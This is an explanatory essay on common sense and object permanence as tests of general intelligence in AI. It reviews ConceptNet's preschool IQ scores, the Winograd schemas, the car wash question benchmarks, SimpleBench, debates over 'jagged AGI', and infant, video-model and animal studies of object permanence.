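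People often extend the paradox from perception and movement to common sense in general. It fits common sense less closely, since a system can learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without having a body. But it explains why an AI system can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard.

### A preschool IQ test for ConceptNet

Ohlsson and colleagues measured this kind of unevenness in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts originally contributed by web users. Each fact consisted of two concepts and a relation between them, such as "a fawn is a deer". The researchers gave ConceptNet the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, a test for children aged four to seven. The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers published only examples they had made up.

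The researchers wrote short programs that reduced each question to a few concepts and returned whatever the database associated with them most strongly. "Why do we have refrigerators in our kitchens?" produced the answer "store food". The method had no step for checking whether an answer made sense, so when asked why people put on sunscreen in summer, the system answered that sunscreen is used for a box.

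Each subtest has a scale on which the average child of a given age scores 10, with a standard deviation of 3. Compared with children who had just turned four, ConceptNet scored as follows:

| Subtest | What the child has to do | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Explain a common word | 13 |
| Similarities | Say what two things have in common | 13 |
| Information | Give a fact about something familiar | 10 |
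| Word Reasoning | Name a thing from one to three clues | 7 |
| Comprehension | Explain a general principle or social custom, usually in answer to a "why" question | 7 |

On the standard combination of subtests, ConceptNet scored a verbal IQ of 100, which is average for a four-year-old. The same answers gave it an IQ of 88 when scored as a five-year-old's and 72 when scored as a seven-year-old's. ConceptNet is a database and has no age, so the choice between these figures was arbitrary.

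ConceptNet earned only two points on Comprehension, the subtest that psychologists most closely associate with common sense. It also made mistakes on other subtests that a child would be unlikely to make, such as guessing "farm" when the clues described a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa and has a mane if it is male. Its five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat, whereas a four-year-old might well say "tiger".

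Ohlsson and colleagues warned against concluding from the result that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. We can infer a lot about a child from an average score because we already know what four-year-olds are like. They can follow a story and ask for a drink, for example, although the test covers neither, and ConceptNet could do neither. The researchers' deliberately simple code was partly to blame for the system's failures, and a better program might have got more out of the same database. Today's chatbots can easily explain sunscreen, so they no longer have this particular weakness.

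### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Around 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense intended to be impossible for a program to pass by such shallow association. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) trace the test from its design to its defeat, the fullest recorded history of any test of this kind.

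A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large. Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A reader gets both right without noticing any ambiguity, but seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers to do so.

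Levesque's rules excluded several shortcuts. He ruled out a pair of sentences in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. He also ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. The organisers planned to pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always chose the nearest noun would be right half the time, while people score around 95%.

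Davis wrote most of the original collection, at about three schemas an hour. For several years, programs did poorly on the test. In the preliminary round of a 2016 competition, which used similar pronoun problems, the best of six programs got 58% right. Researchers then turned to language models trained on very large amounts of text, and trained some of them further on pronoun problems. One such system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November.

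Few people concluded that machines had acquired common sense between May and November. Some of the schemas were easier than Levesque intended. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People seldom repair trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" means. Other researchers counted 37 such sentences among the 273, too few to explain a score of 90%. A later study also attributed the high scores to lenient scoring and to answers that had leaked into training data. It found that models did much worse after correcting for these problems.

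The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in a 2011 email to Davis. He expected the prize to attract clever engineers who would find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now agree that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense, let alone for intelligence. They have some authority on the question because two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped to build the test. They are not wholly disinterested, since Davis and another co-author, Gary Marcus, have long argued that language models lack common sense.

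The designers had believed that a system able to handle the schemas would also have much broader knowledge. This is a safe assumption about people, since a person who understands why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase also knows many other everyday facts about trophies and suitcases. The 2019 systems showed that a machine could handle the schemas without that broader knowledge.

### Walking to the car wash

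A newer question spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, put the question to many more models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 chose walking. He then asked each model ten times. Only five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose driving every time, and 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

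Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% of them chose driving. This was lower than he expected and complicates the claim that no human would make the mistake. Some participants probably clicked through quickly. Still, GPT-5 did about as well as the people surveyed.

Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving on its first attempt, but for the wrong reason. It argued that walking burns calories and that growing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in the ten later attempts, but recommended walking every time.

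Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found a way to detect such lucky answers. Suppose a model has simply learned that driving is the safe choice. It will pass the original test, but it will also recommend driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a change of a few words at most removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the object to be moved is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. They measured what they call selectivity:

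S = p(A) − p(R)

p(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding action when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the requirement is gone. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that always gets both versions right scores 1.

| | Requirement applies, p(A) | Requirement removed, p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
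| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in nearly a fifth of cases it acted on one that didn't exist. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed. The best models still come close to it, and their remaining errors on this test come mostly from too much caution.

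In another experiment, the team varied the distance to the car wash. A model that takes into account that the car must be there should recommend driving whether the trip is ten metres or ten kilometres. The researchers looked at the probabilities that seven open-weight models assigned to "walk" and "drive". Six favoured walking at short range and switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their probabilities changed with distance in much the same way as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car made driving somewhat more likely at every distance, but it did not override the effect of distance as it should have.

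#### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

These mistakes do not necessarily mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, and it answered wrongly every time. When Jo instructed the model to set out the situation and the task before answering, without telling it anything new about cars, it was right 85% of the time.

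*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly in 100 attempts when given the same instructions alone. The instructions worked in only 0 to 30% of attempts when they were placed inside the kind of long prompt a commercial product might use.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 1,145 trick questions. Each describes a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. A model passes only if it points out the problem and declines to carry out the plan. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight scored below 30%.

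Some models explicitly recognised the trap and complied anyway, GLM-5.1 in 86% of such cases. When the researchers removed the misleading framing from such questions, the models could often supply the missing fact. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it, which fits Jo's result.

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement in Li and colleagues' pairs, but it avoided only 44.5% of Wu and colleagues' traps. The tests differ in at least two ways. Li and colleagues asked the model to choose between a right and a wrong action, while Wu and colleagues asked for help with a plan and left it to the model to object. Wu and colleagues also rewrote their questions until a strong model failed them. Questions chosen this way will produce low scores almost regardless of a model's general ability, and the researchers state that the set does not estimate how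 often such failures occur in everyday use.

#### What had changed by May 2026

In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks repeated a version of the car wash question in May 2026 through the chat products that ordinary subscribers use. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 passed when they could set the length of their own reasoning. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 passed with reasoning on, but GPT-5.4 failed. With reasoning off, all four failed in exactly the same words. DeepSeek R1 had reached the right answer in April and then reversed it, but in May it answered correctly. Every version of Qwen3.6-Plus failed.

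Horrocks recorded a single attempt for each setting, and Wunderlich's results show how unreliable one attempt can be. The question was also famous by May, and Horrocks acknowledges that it may have been in the Claude models' training data, the same problem that undermined the Winograd schemas. Li and colleagues' unfamiliar questions are therefore better evidence of progress than the original question. The five strongest models in their study missed at most 4% of hidden requirements. Across all ten models, the misses were concentrated in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be in a particular place.

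### SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests common sense with a wider range of questions about space, time and social situations, many of which contain a trick. In a made-up question of this type, Tom lights six birthday candles, blows out two right away and leaves the room for three hours. How many candles are left when he comes back? The answer is two, because the four he left burning have burned away. Someone who only subtracts two from six would wrongly answer four.

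Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 questions with six options each. A model's score is its average over five runs, and guessing would get about 17%. The test's creator, Philip of AI Explained, kept the questions private so models could not learn the answers. When he introduced the test, he said English speakers could score above 90%, while leading models got less than half right.

The gap has since nearly closed, and people may no longer be ahead. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on an early version of the SimpleBench leaderboard, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 76.4%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives Claude Fable 81.9%, just below the human baseline of 83.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists September 2026 scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but Tabbit, which sells a web browser,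 marks these figures as unverified.

It hardly matters whether these models score above or below the human baseline, because the baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, or 225 answers in all. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, and Claude Fable's 81.9% and Fable 5.1's reported 86.6% both fall within it. The safest conclusion is that the best models now do about as well on these questions as a small group of ordinary people, whereas the best models in 2024 did far worse.

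### Jagged AGI

Researchers often call this mixture of strengths above the human level and weaknesses below it a jagged profile. Such combinations are rare among people. Some commentators think a system with a jagged profile can already deserve to be called AGI.

On the day OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he thought it was AGI. He invited doubters to ask it many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. His argument relied on the breadth of o3's abilities. A person who can discuss nearly any subject well is generally intelligent by any ordinary standard, and Cowen saw no reason to require more of a machine.

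A few days later Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, suggested the term "jagged AGI" for o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. To illustrate the gaps in their abilities, he gave o3 a changed version of an old riddle about a surgeon and an injured boy. In the original, the boy's father was also in the accident, and the surgeon turns out to be the boy's mother. Mollick's version left out the father, so there was no puzzle to solve, but o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick thought such models could do enough superhuman work to change people's lives, although it took human expertise to find out where they would fail.

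In 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80%, according to R&D World. He expected to reach it within a couple of years in a form that is "still going to be jagged", but said the floor would rise until AI could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His position is more demanding than Mollick's because it allows AGI to be much better at some tasks than at others, but not to be bad at the ordinary ones.

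Marcus responded to such claims by saying that anyone who studies these systems methodically will find them doing "stupid things all the time". He gave the example of wiring diagrams that could kill someone who followed them. Brockman also said that the systems still struggled with some very basic tasks, but he and Marcus disagree about how much these gaps matter.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend jagged systems in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which builds on the work of Susan Schneider. Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some tasks and falls well below them at others. She distinguishes general intelligence in a loose sense, the ability to combine information from different subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, from what she calls strict AGI, which would behave just like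 a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chatbots would have to lose some of their skills to qualify as strict AGI. She therefore expects that AI could surpass people in most respects without ever going through a humanlike stage.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this but have doubts about the word "savant", which has been used in stereotypes of autistic people. They prefer the term "strange intelligence", which they contrast with the "familiar intelligence" of typical humans.

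They start by defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. No finite being can succeed in all of them. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody counts this against their general intelligence.

One argument against defining AGI by a single score is that there is no neutral way to list all possible goals and decide how much each one counts. One researcher might give most weight to language and another to vision, and the two could rank the same systems differently without either being wrong. On this view, intelligence has many dimensions, and any single score depends on someone's choice of weights.

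In people, skill at IQ puzzles may be a sign of other skills, because people have similar brains and similar upbringings. AI systems don't share these, so their abilities are likely to combine differently. Image classifiers, for example, can identify objects in a huge range of pictures, but a change too small for a human to see may lead them to the wrong label. Experiments suggest that the classifier is then responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't perceive. People also misperceive some images, such as optical illusions.

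If these premises are right, a system's result on one task is weak evidence of its other abilities. Neither a single bizarre mistake posted by a critic nor a high IQ score posted by an enthusiast can then show whether the system has general intelligence.

Some comparisons between systems don't depend on how tasks are weighted, which weakens the premise about weights. If one system beats another at nearly every task, almost any choice of weights will put it first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

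The premise about how abilities go together also needs some qualification. Krakauer found a general factor among models, so a model's result on one benchmark is some evidence about its results on others. But that factor comes from exam-like tests, and doing well on those doesn't show whether a model will remember to take the car to the car wash.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument supports "jagged AGI" less than its conclusion suggests. They treat general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of goals and environments, and they would drop the category of AGI altogether. Someone who wants to call o3 an AGI can use their argument to dismiss a failed riddle, but not to show that o3 passed some threshold, because their account doesn't include one.

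### The objection from reliability

Critics can object that AI systems' failures are frequent and ordinary, even if they accept that one strange failure proves little. In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues granted that no person or computer performs perfectly, but thought that AI systems made errors that were too frequent and too serious for them to be reliable without a great deal of help. On this view, frequent elementary mistakes make a system worse at whatever it does, rather than merely reflecting an unfamiliar mixture of talents.

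The objection works even with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. If intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals, a system that often fails to achieve simple ones has less of it. More goals depend on elementary knowledge than on most specialised skills. For example, a person can plan a wedding without knowing how to play chess, but will have trouble if they forget that the cake, the chairs and the rings have to be in the right place.

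Small error rates compound over long tasks. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step has a 1% chance of an elementary mistake, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it rises to about 90%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A system that checks its own work could do much better.

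The comparison with optical illusions also supports the critics. An illusion fools the same person in the same way each time, so people learn not to trust their eyes and to measure instead. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven runs and incorrectly in three, with nothing in the question to explain the difference. Users can't easily learn to work around an error that appears only in some runs.

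People are unreliable too, and more than a quarter of those in Wunderlich's survey chose to walk. In real life they would probably notice their mistake on the way, if not before. An AI system that can act and see the results may recover in the same way, but a two-choice question doesn't test whether either would.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often elementary errors occur and go uncorrected in ordinary use. The tests described here are good for finding gaps in models' abilities, but they can't show how often users will encounter those gaps, because the questions were chosen to be ones that people find easy and models were likely to get wrong.

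## Object permanence as a test of general intelligence

If elementary mistakes separate AI systems from people, one could define AGI by an elementary ability instead of a high score. The usual candidate is object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist. Psychologists have studied it for almost a century with tests that need no language, so in principle the same test can work for a baby, a bird and a machine.

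### Hidden toys and the A-not-B error

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget developed his account of object permanence in the 1930s, largely by hiding toys from his own three children. A six-month-old reaching for a toy would give up when a cloth covered it, as if the toy had ceased to exist. From about eight months, babies lifted the cloth but made a mistake now known as the A-not-B error. An adult hides a toy under cloth A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it under cloth B while the baby watches, and the baby looks under A again.

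Most babies stop doing this around their first birthday. Piaget dated full object permanence to between 18 months and two years, when children can find a toy that someone has moved inside a closed hand. He thought a younger baby understood the toy only as part of an action that had worked before, and not yet as a thing with its own location.

A baby may make this error, and so fail Piaget's test, even if it understands that the hidden toy still exists. Babies make the error more often the longer they have to wait before reaching, which suggests a problem with memory. They may also be unable to suppress a movement they have just repeated. In one later experiment, babies made the same mistake with two lids and no hidden toy.

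### Looking time

In a 1985 study, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds without requiring them to reach for anything. Each baby watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the baby lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen kept going through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with the full swing. A control experiment, with the box beside the screen and out of its way, supported the view that the babies expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

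*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the earliest such findings at three and a half months, long before the age at which Piaget's babies lifted the cloth. Psychologists still disagree about what the looking shows. Babies may look longer at a full swing simply because they like movement, and it contains more movement than a partial one. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues reported that babies who had not first watched the full swing until they were bored looked longer at it whether or not it was impossible. Other critics suspected that some babies in such studies were still attracted to a familiar sight.

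Defenders reply that babies also look longer at very different kinds of impossible events, which a liking for movement can't easily explain. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson added evidence from babies' actions in 2015. Eleven-month-olds who had seen an object appear to pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it appear to float tended to drop it. The babies seemed to be checking the particular thing that had gone wrong. But they were much older, so the result doesn't settle what a five-month-old expects.

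Looking time also doesn't show where the expectation comes from. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that are mobile soon after birth, notes that the findings from infants are compatible with either very early learning or an ability that requires no learning.

### Predictions from video

Researchers have adapted the looking-time method for programs that predict video. The program sees the start of a clip and predicts the rest. Its prediction error, the distance between what it predicted and what happened, takes the place of looking time, and researchers usually call it surprise. For a matched pair of clips,

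S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average error. A positive S counts as a correct answer, so guessing gets 50%.

PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, was an early success. After learning from as little as 28 hours of animated video, it showed higher error for impossible events of all five kinds tested, including objects that failed to persist behind a screen. PLATO represents a scene as a set of separate objects, as Xu and Cai (2026) explain in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, and its designers gave it outlines of those objects. A comparison model that did not represent objects separately did worse. Piloto and colleagues compared PLATO only with other programs, not with people watching the same clips.

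Meta's V-JEPA trained on ordinary videos by predicting masked parts in an abstract internal code rather than pixel by pixel. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the study, has long favoured this design. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, where it picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel-lab. A model that predicted pixels and two multimodal chatbots, which accept video as well as text, did little better than untrained networks.

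On IntPhys, V-JEPA also matched or beat online volunteers in every category, although both did worse when the violation happened behind a screen. On object permanence alone, a smaller version of the model scored 86% on IntPhys, 71% on GRASP and 72% on InfLevel-lab, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%.

Meta researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Each scene comes as four videos, so that an outcome that is possible in one setting is impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight ahead on a clear path but not through a brick. A program therefore can't pass by learning to treat one kind of movement as impossible. The 1,416 videos look realistic, hide objects for longer than earlier tests did, and often hide them by moving the camera.

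V-JEPA fell from 98% on the old test to 54% on the new one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, came first among the models with 57.5%, and the best chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6%. People got 96.4%. The results for object permanence alone were slightly better:

| IntPhys 2, permanence (chance 50%) | Fixed camera | Moving camera |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 58.8% |
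| People | 100% | 99.3% |

The gap between people and models is large, but both sets of scores are inflated. The models' scores are the best from several configurations, and the human scores are majority votes of three people. If three people make independent errors and each is right 89% of the time, their majority will be right about 96% of the time. One typical person would still have scored much higher than every model.

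Training a classifier on a model's internal states, instead of measuring its prediction error, improves the results only somewhat. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested several video generators and video encoders this way, and all of them scored between roughly 55% and 68% on the different parts of IntPhys 2.

#### Whether prediction error is surprise

Measuring surprise in machines has much the same problem as measuring infants' looking time. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball stopped at platform height in one clip and kept falling in the other. Physically, it should stop at the platform and keep falling through the gap. The model's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped in both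 settings, so the error followed the ball's movement rather than the laws of physics. On the platform, the impossible clip therefore produced less "surprise" than the possible one.

They also set a fixed cut-off above which a clip would count as impossible. It gave 53.9% accuracy, against 50% for chance, and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips. This experiment tested solidity rather than object permanence, but it casts doubt on the measure that both kinds of test use. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that another video model's error is higher when an object suddenly jumps to a new place, which might suggest object permanence, but Hristov and colleagues found that the same model's error also responds to a change of colour.

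Xu and Cai tested whether the error at least appears in the right place by comparing the average error over a whole clip with the error in the part of the picture where the violation happens. For one model, trained on video from cameras worn by babies and toddlers, the two measures led to different results on 28.7% of pairs. But that figure comes from an early stage of training, when the model was right less than half the time by either measure. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. A second model is clearer evidence that the average can mislead. It scored about 80% on clips about continuous movement when Xu and Cai averaged the error over the whole picture, but 54% when they looked only at the violation.

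#### Generating what comes next

Video generators allow a more direct test, because anyone can watch what they produce. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 of them the first half of an animation and had them generate the second half. In one animation, three balls rolled into parallel tunnels, and Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth ball at the exit. In another, a turntable carried three cups through half a turn, with a ball under the cup at the front. Seedance 2.5 animated the turn correctly but then lifted the cup that was now at the front, although the cup with the ball had moved to the back.

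Twenty raters compared the results in pairs, judging natural movement and fidelity to the prompt as well as object permanence, and the researchers turned their preferences into a ranking. The ranking has no chance level or human baseline, and it can't show whether even the winner maintains object permanence most of the time. The failures are more informative than the ranking, since no adult who understood the scene would expect a fourth ball.

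### Answers in text

A chatbot that accepts video can answer a question about it. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps the cups, and the viewer says where the ball is. A viewer who guesses at random is right 33% of the time.

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) found that leading models did no better than chance at locating the ball after five swaps. Most were nearly perfect when there were no swaps and the ball stayed hidden under its cup, which is the simplest form of object permanence, but a single swap lowered their scores sharply. Gemini 3 models failed even without swaps when asked where the ball ended up, because they described swaps that hadn't happened. They were nearly always right when asked where the ball was at the start.

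Earlier scores had hidden this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro got 80% on the cup games in an existing test, but some of those videos used transparent or differently coloured cups. It got 31% on the videos with three identical cups and at least one swap.

Later in the year Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, reported much better results for models that could reason at length before answering:

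| Correct answers (chance 33%) | 5 swaps | 16 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering at once | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96% | 34% |
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 91% |

The researchers trained RecurrentVLM, their own small model, on shell games. They attribute the other models' failures to how those models process video. Each swap has to be combined with the result of the previous one, but an ordinary model passes information through a fixed number of layers, so it can track only a limited number of swaps when it answers immediately. Writing down the ball's position after each swap avoids this limit, but it takes hundreds of words and carries a growing risk of error.

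Ye and colleagues list no human score and describe the task as effortless for people. That is plausible for five slow swaps but less obvious for sixteen, since street hustlers make a living from the game. Failing at sixteen swaps is better evidence of trouble with tracking and concentration than of not understanding that the ball still exists.

### Action in a simulated space

Piaget tested object permanence by having babies search for a hidden toy. The closest equivalent for machines is a set of tasks in Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tests taken from animal research. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of task, in which a reward drops into one of three walled areas, falls down one of several holes, or rolls behind a wall. Each task has a control version in which the reward stays visible, which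 helps researchers tell whether a program fails because it forgets the reward or because it can't steer.

The researchers tested programs that had learned by trial and error. For comparison, they ran programs that moved at random and one that had no memory and followed simple rules, such as approaching any visible reward. The trained program discussed here is the one with the best overall score.

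| Success rate | Random | Rules, no memory | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled areas, reward visible | 12.5% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Walled areas, reward hidden | 6.7% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Holes, reward visible | 8.7% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| Holes, reward hidden | 3.3% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Rolling reward, visible | 7.2% | 68.4% | 40.6% |
| Rolling reward, hidden | 3.1% | about 48% | 21.4% |

Thirty children aged four to seven passed 73.6% of their tasks. Across all tasks, the memoryless program passed 42.8%, random movement 8.9%, and the ten trained programs between 0.9% and 20.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the children, because most of their tasks involved hidden rewards and most of the programs' tasks did not.

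The trained program's results on the task with holes are the clearest evidence of a missing ability. It reached the reward 70% of the time when it could see it and 6% when it couldn't. But a program with no memory passed the rolling task nearly half the time, so a program can pass that task without object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues point out that going behind the largest wall would solve many of these tasks, and that returning to where the reward was last visible would solve the ones with holes and walled areas. Neither strategy alone would be enough to do well on all three.

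*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) tested language models by having them control the simulated animal, and children outperformed them too. The gap may have narrowed with newer models.

### The Piaget-MacGyver Room

In 2012, Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato proposed testing general intelligence with Piaget's methods. They called the proposal the Piaget-MacGyver Room, after the psychologist and MacGyver, a television hero who gets out of trouble using whatever is lying around. The room contains roughly what a psychologist would use to find out which of Piaget's stages a student had reached. The machine's builders know in advance what is in the room, but not what the test will be. A machine counts as generally intelligent if and only if it can pass any test that someone could make from those materials.

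This requires far more than finding a hidden toy. Bringsjord and Licato were most interested in Piaget's last stage, in which adolescents form hypotheses and work out their consequences. Keeping the tests secret also addresses the objection that a machine may have practised the type of question in an IQ puzzle. Builders who know only the materials can prepare their machine for some tests but not all.

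The words "any test" cause difficulties because no number of passes could establish that a machine would pass every possible test. In practice, examiners would have to choose a sample of tests and a pass mark. "If and only if" is also too strict, because many adults do badly on some of Piaget's tasks for adolescents, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The proposal has lasted despite these problems, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes the room in its list of proposed tests, while noting that no test is generally accepted.

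### Passing without general intelligence

A very short program can pass a basic test of object permanence. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling towards a screen 0.5 metres wide. The program compares two frames taken a tenth of a second apart, finds that the ball has moved 0.1 metres, and calculates a speed of 1 metre per second. When the ball disappears behind the screen, the program predicts when it will come out (ignoring the width of the ball):

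t(out) = t(in) + width ÷ speed = t(in) + 0.5 ÷ 1

The ball should reappear half a second after it vanished. The error is zero if it does and grows with every frame if it never reappears. Given pairs of clips, one in which the ball reappears on time and one in which it never does, the program will score 100% because its error will be higher for the impossible clip in each pair.

The program can do nothing else. If a brick behind the screen stops the ball, it will treat this normal event as a violation. It also can't handle a ball that someone picks up, or tell a ball from a bus.

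The definition fails whether or not the program's arithmetic counts as object permanence. If it does, object permanence isn't enough for general intelligence. If it doesn't, passing the test isn't enough to show object permanence, let alone general intelligence.

Researchers have deliberately built more elaborate versions of this program. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes 30 artificial agents used to test a measurement method in Animal-AI. Some of them, the "fraudsters", behaved in sophisticated ways that could be mistaken for object permanence. RecurrentVLM's success is genuine but narrow. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 57 percentage points at sixteen swaps, but nobody would call it the more generally intelligent of the two.

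A tester can make the short program fail by adding bricks, boxes and second balls. Its author can then add a rule for each, and the tester can think of something else. Adding rules would eventually fail against a large and varied enough set of tests, but those tests would cover much more than whether hidden things exist, so the definition would no longer depend on object permanence in particular.

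#### Newly hatched chicks

Chicks can walk soon after hatching and will follow the first conspicuous object they see, so researchers can hide that object and watch where the chicks go. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, two-day-old chicks pass some of the tests for the stage at which Piaget's babies began to lift a cloth to find a hidden object. They can choose the screen hiding the object they have become attached to, but they find it harder to work out from a ball's direction of movement where it will stop.

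*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers raised chicks in a virtual world where objects did not persist when hidden. The chicks saw thousands of these violations and no normal events, but they still behaved as if hidden objects persisted, just like chicks raised with normal events. The researchers concluded that object permanence develops before hatching.

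Object permanence in two-day-old chicks counts against the view that the ability amounts to human-level general intelligence. The experiment also suggests a deeper problem, because on many accounts, including Wang's, intelligence involves adapting to one's circumstances, and these chicks did not adapt. They expected hidden objects to still exist, although everything they had seen should have taught them that hidden objects vanish. Their expectation is correct and very useful in the real world, but an animal can have it without being a flexible learner about objects at all.

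### Systems that never see an object

Object permanence might still be necessary for general intelligence, even if it isn't sufficient. A system that works only through text is hard to judge by this standard, because it sees no objects and so can't fail Piaget's test the way a baby does. It could still write software, draft contracts and prove theorems.

Whether AGI needs object permanence depends on what it is supposed to do. Gubrud's AGI had to be able to run a factory, where a robot would need to remember parts hidden in closed boxes. Brockman's AGI does intellectual work on a computer, and much of that work involves no physical objects.

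A defender could answer that text poses a version of the problem too. If a character in a story puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, a reader has to remember where they are, even if later sentences don't mention them. Liu and Lee argue that keeping track of five or more identical objects in a video belongs to the same class of computational problem as following the moves of a chess game or the people in a narrative. People blind from birth also know that objects persist, so the ability can't depend on sight.

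There is good reason to think that any generally intelligent system must keep track of things it can't currently observe. But that requirement is broader than object permanence, since it also covers things like a bank balance or a promise. A text-only system could meet it and still be bad at predicting what a ball will do behind a screen.

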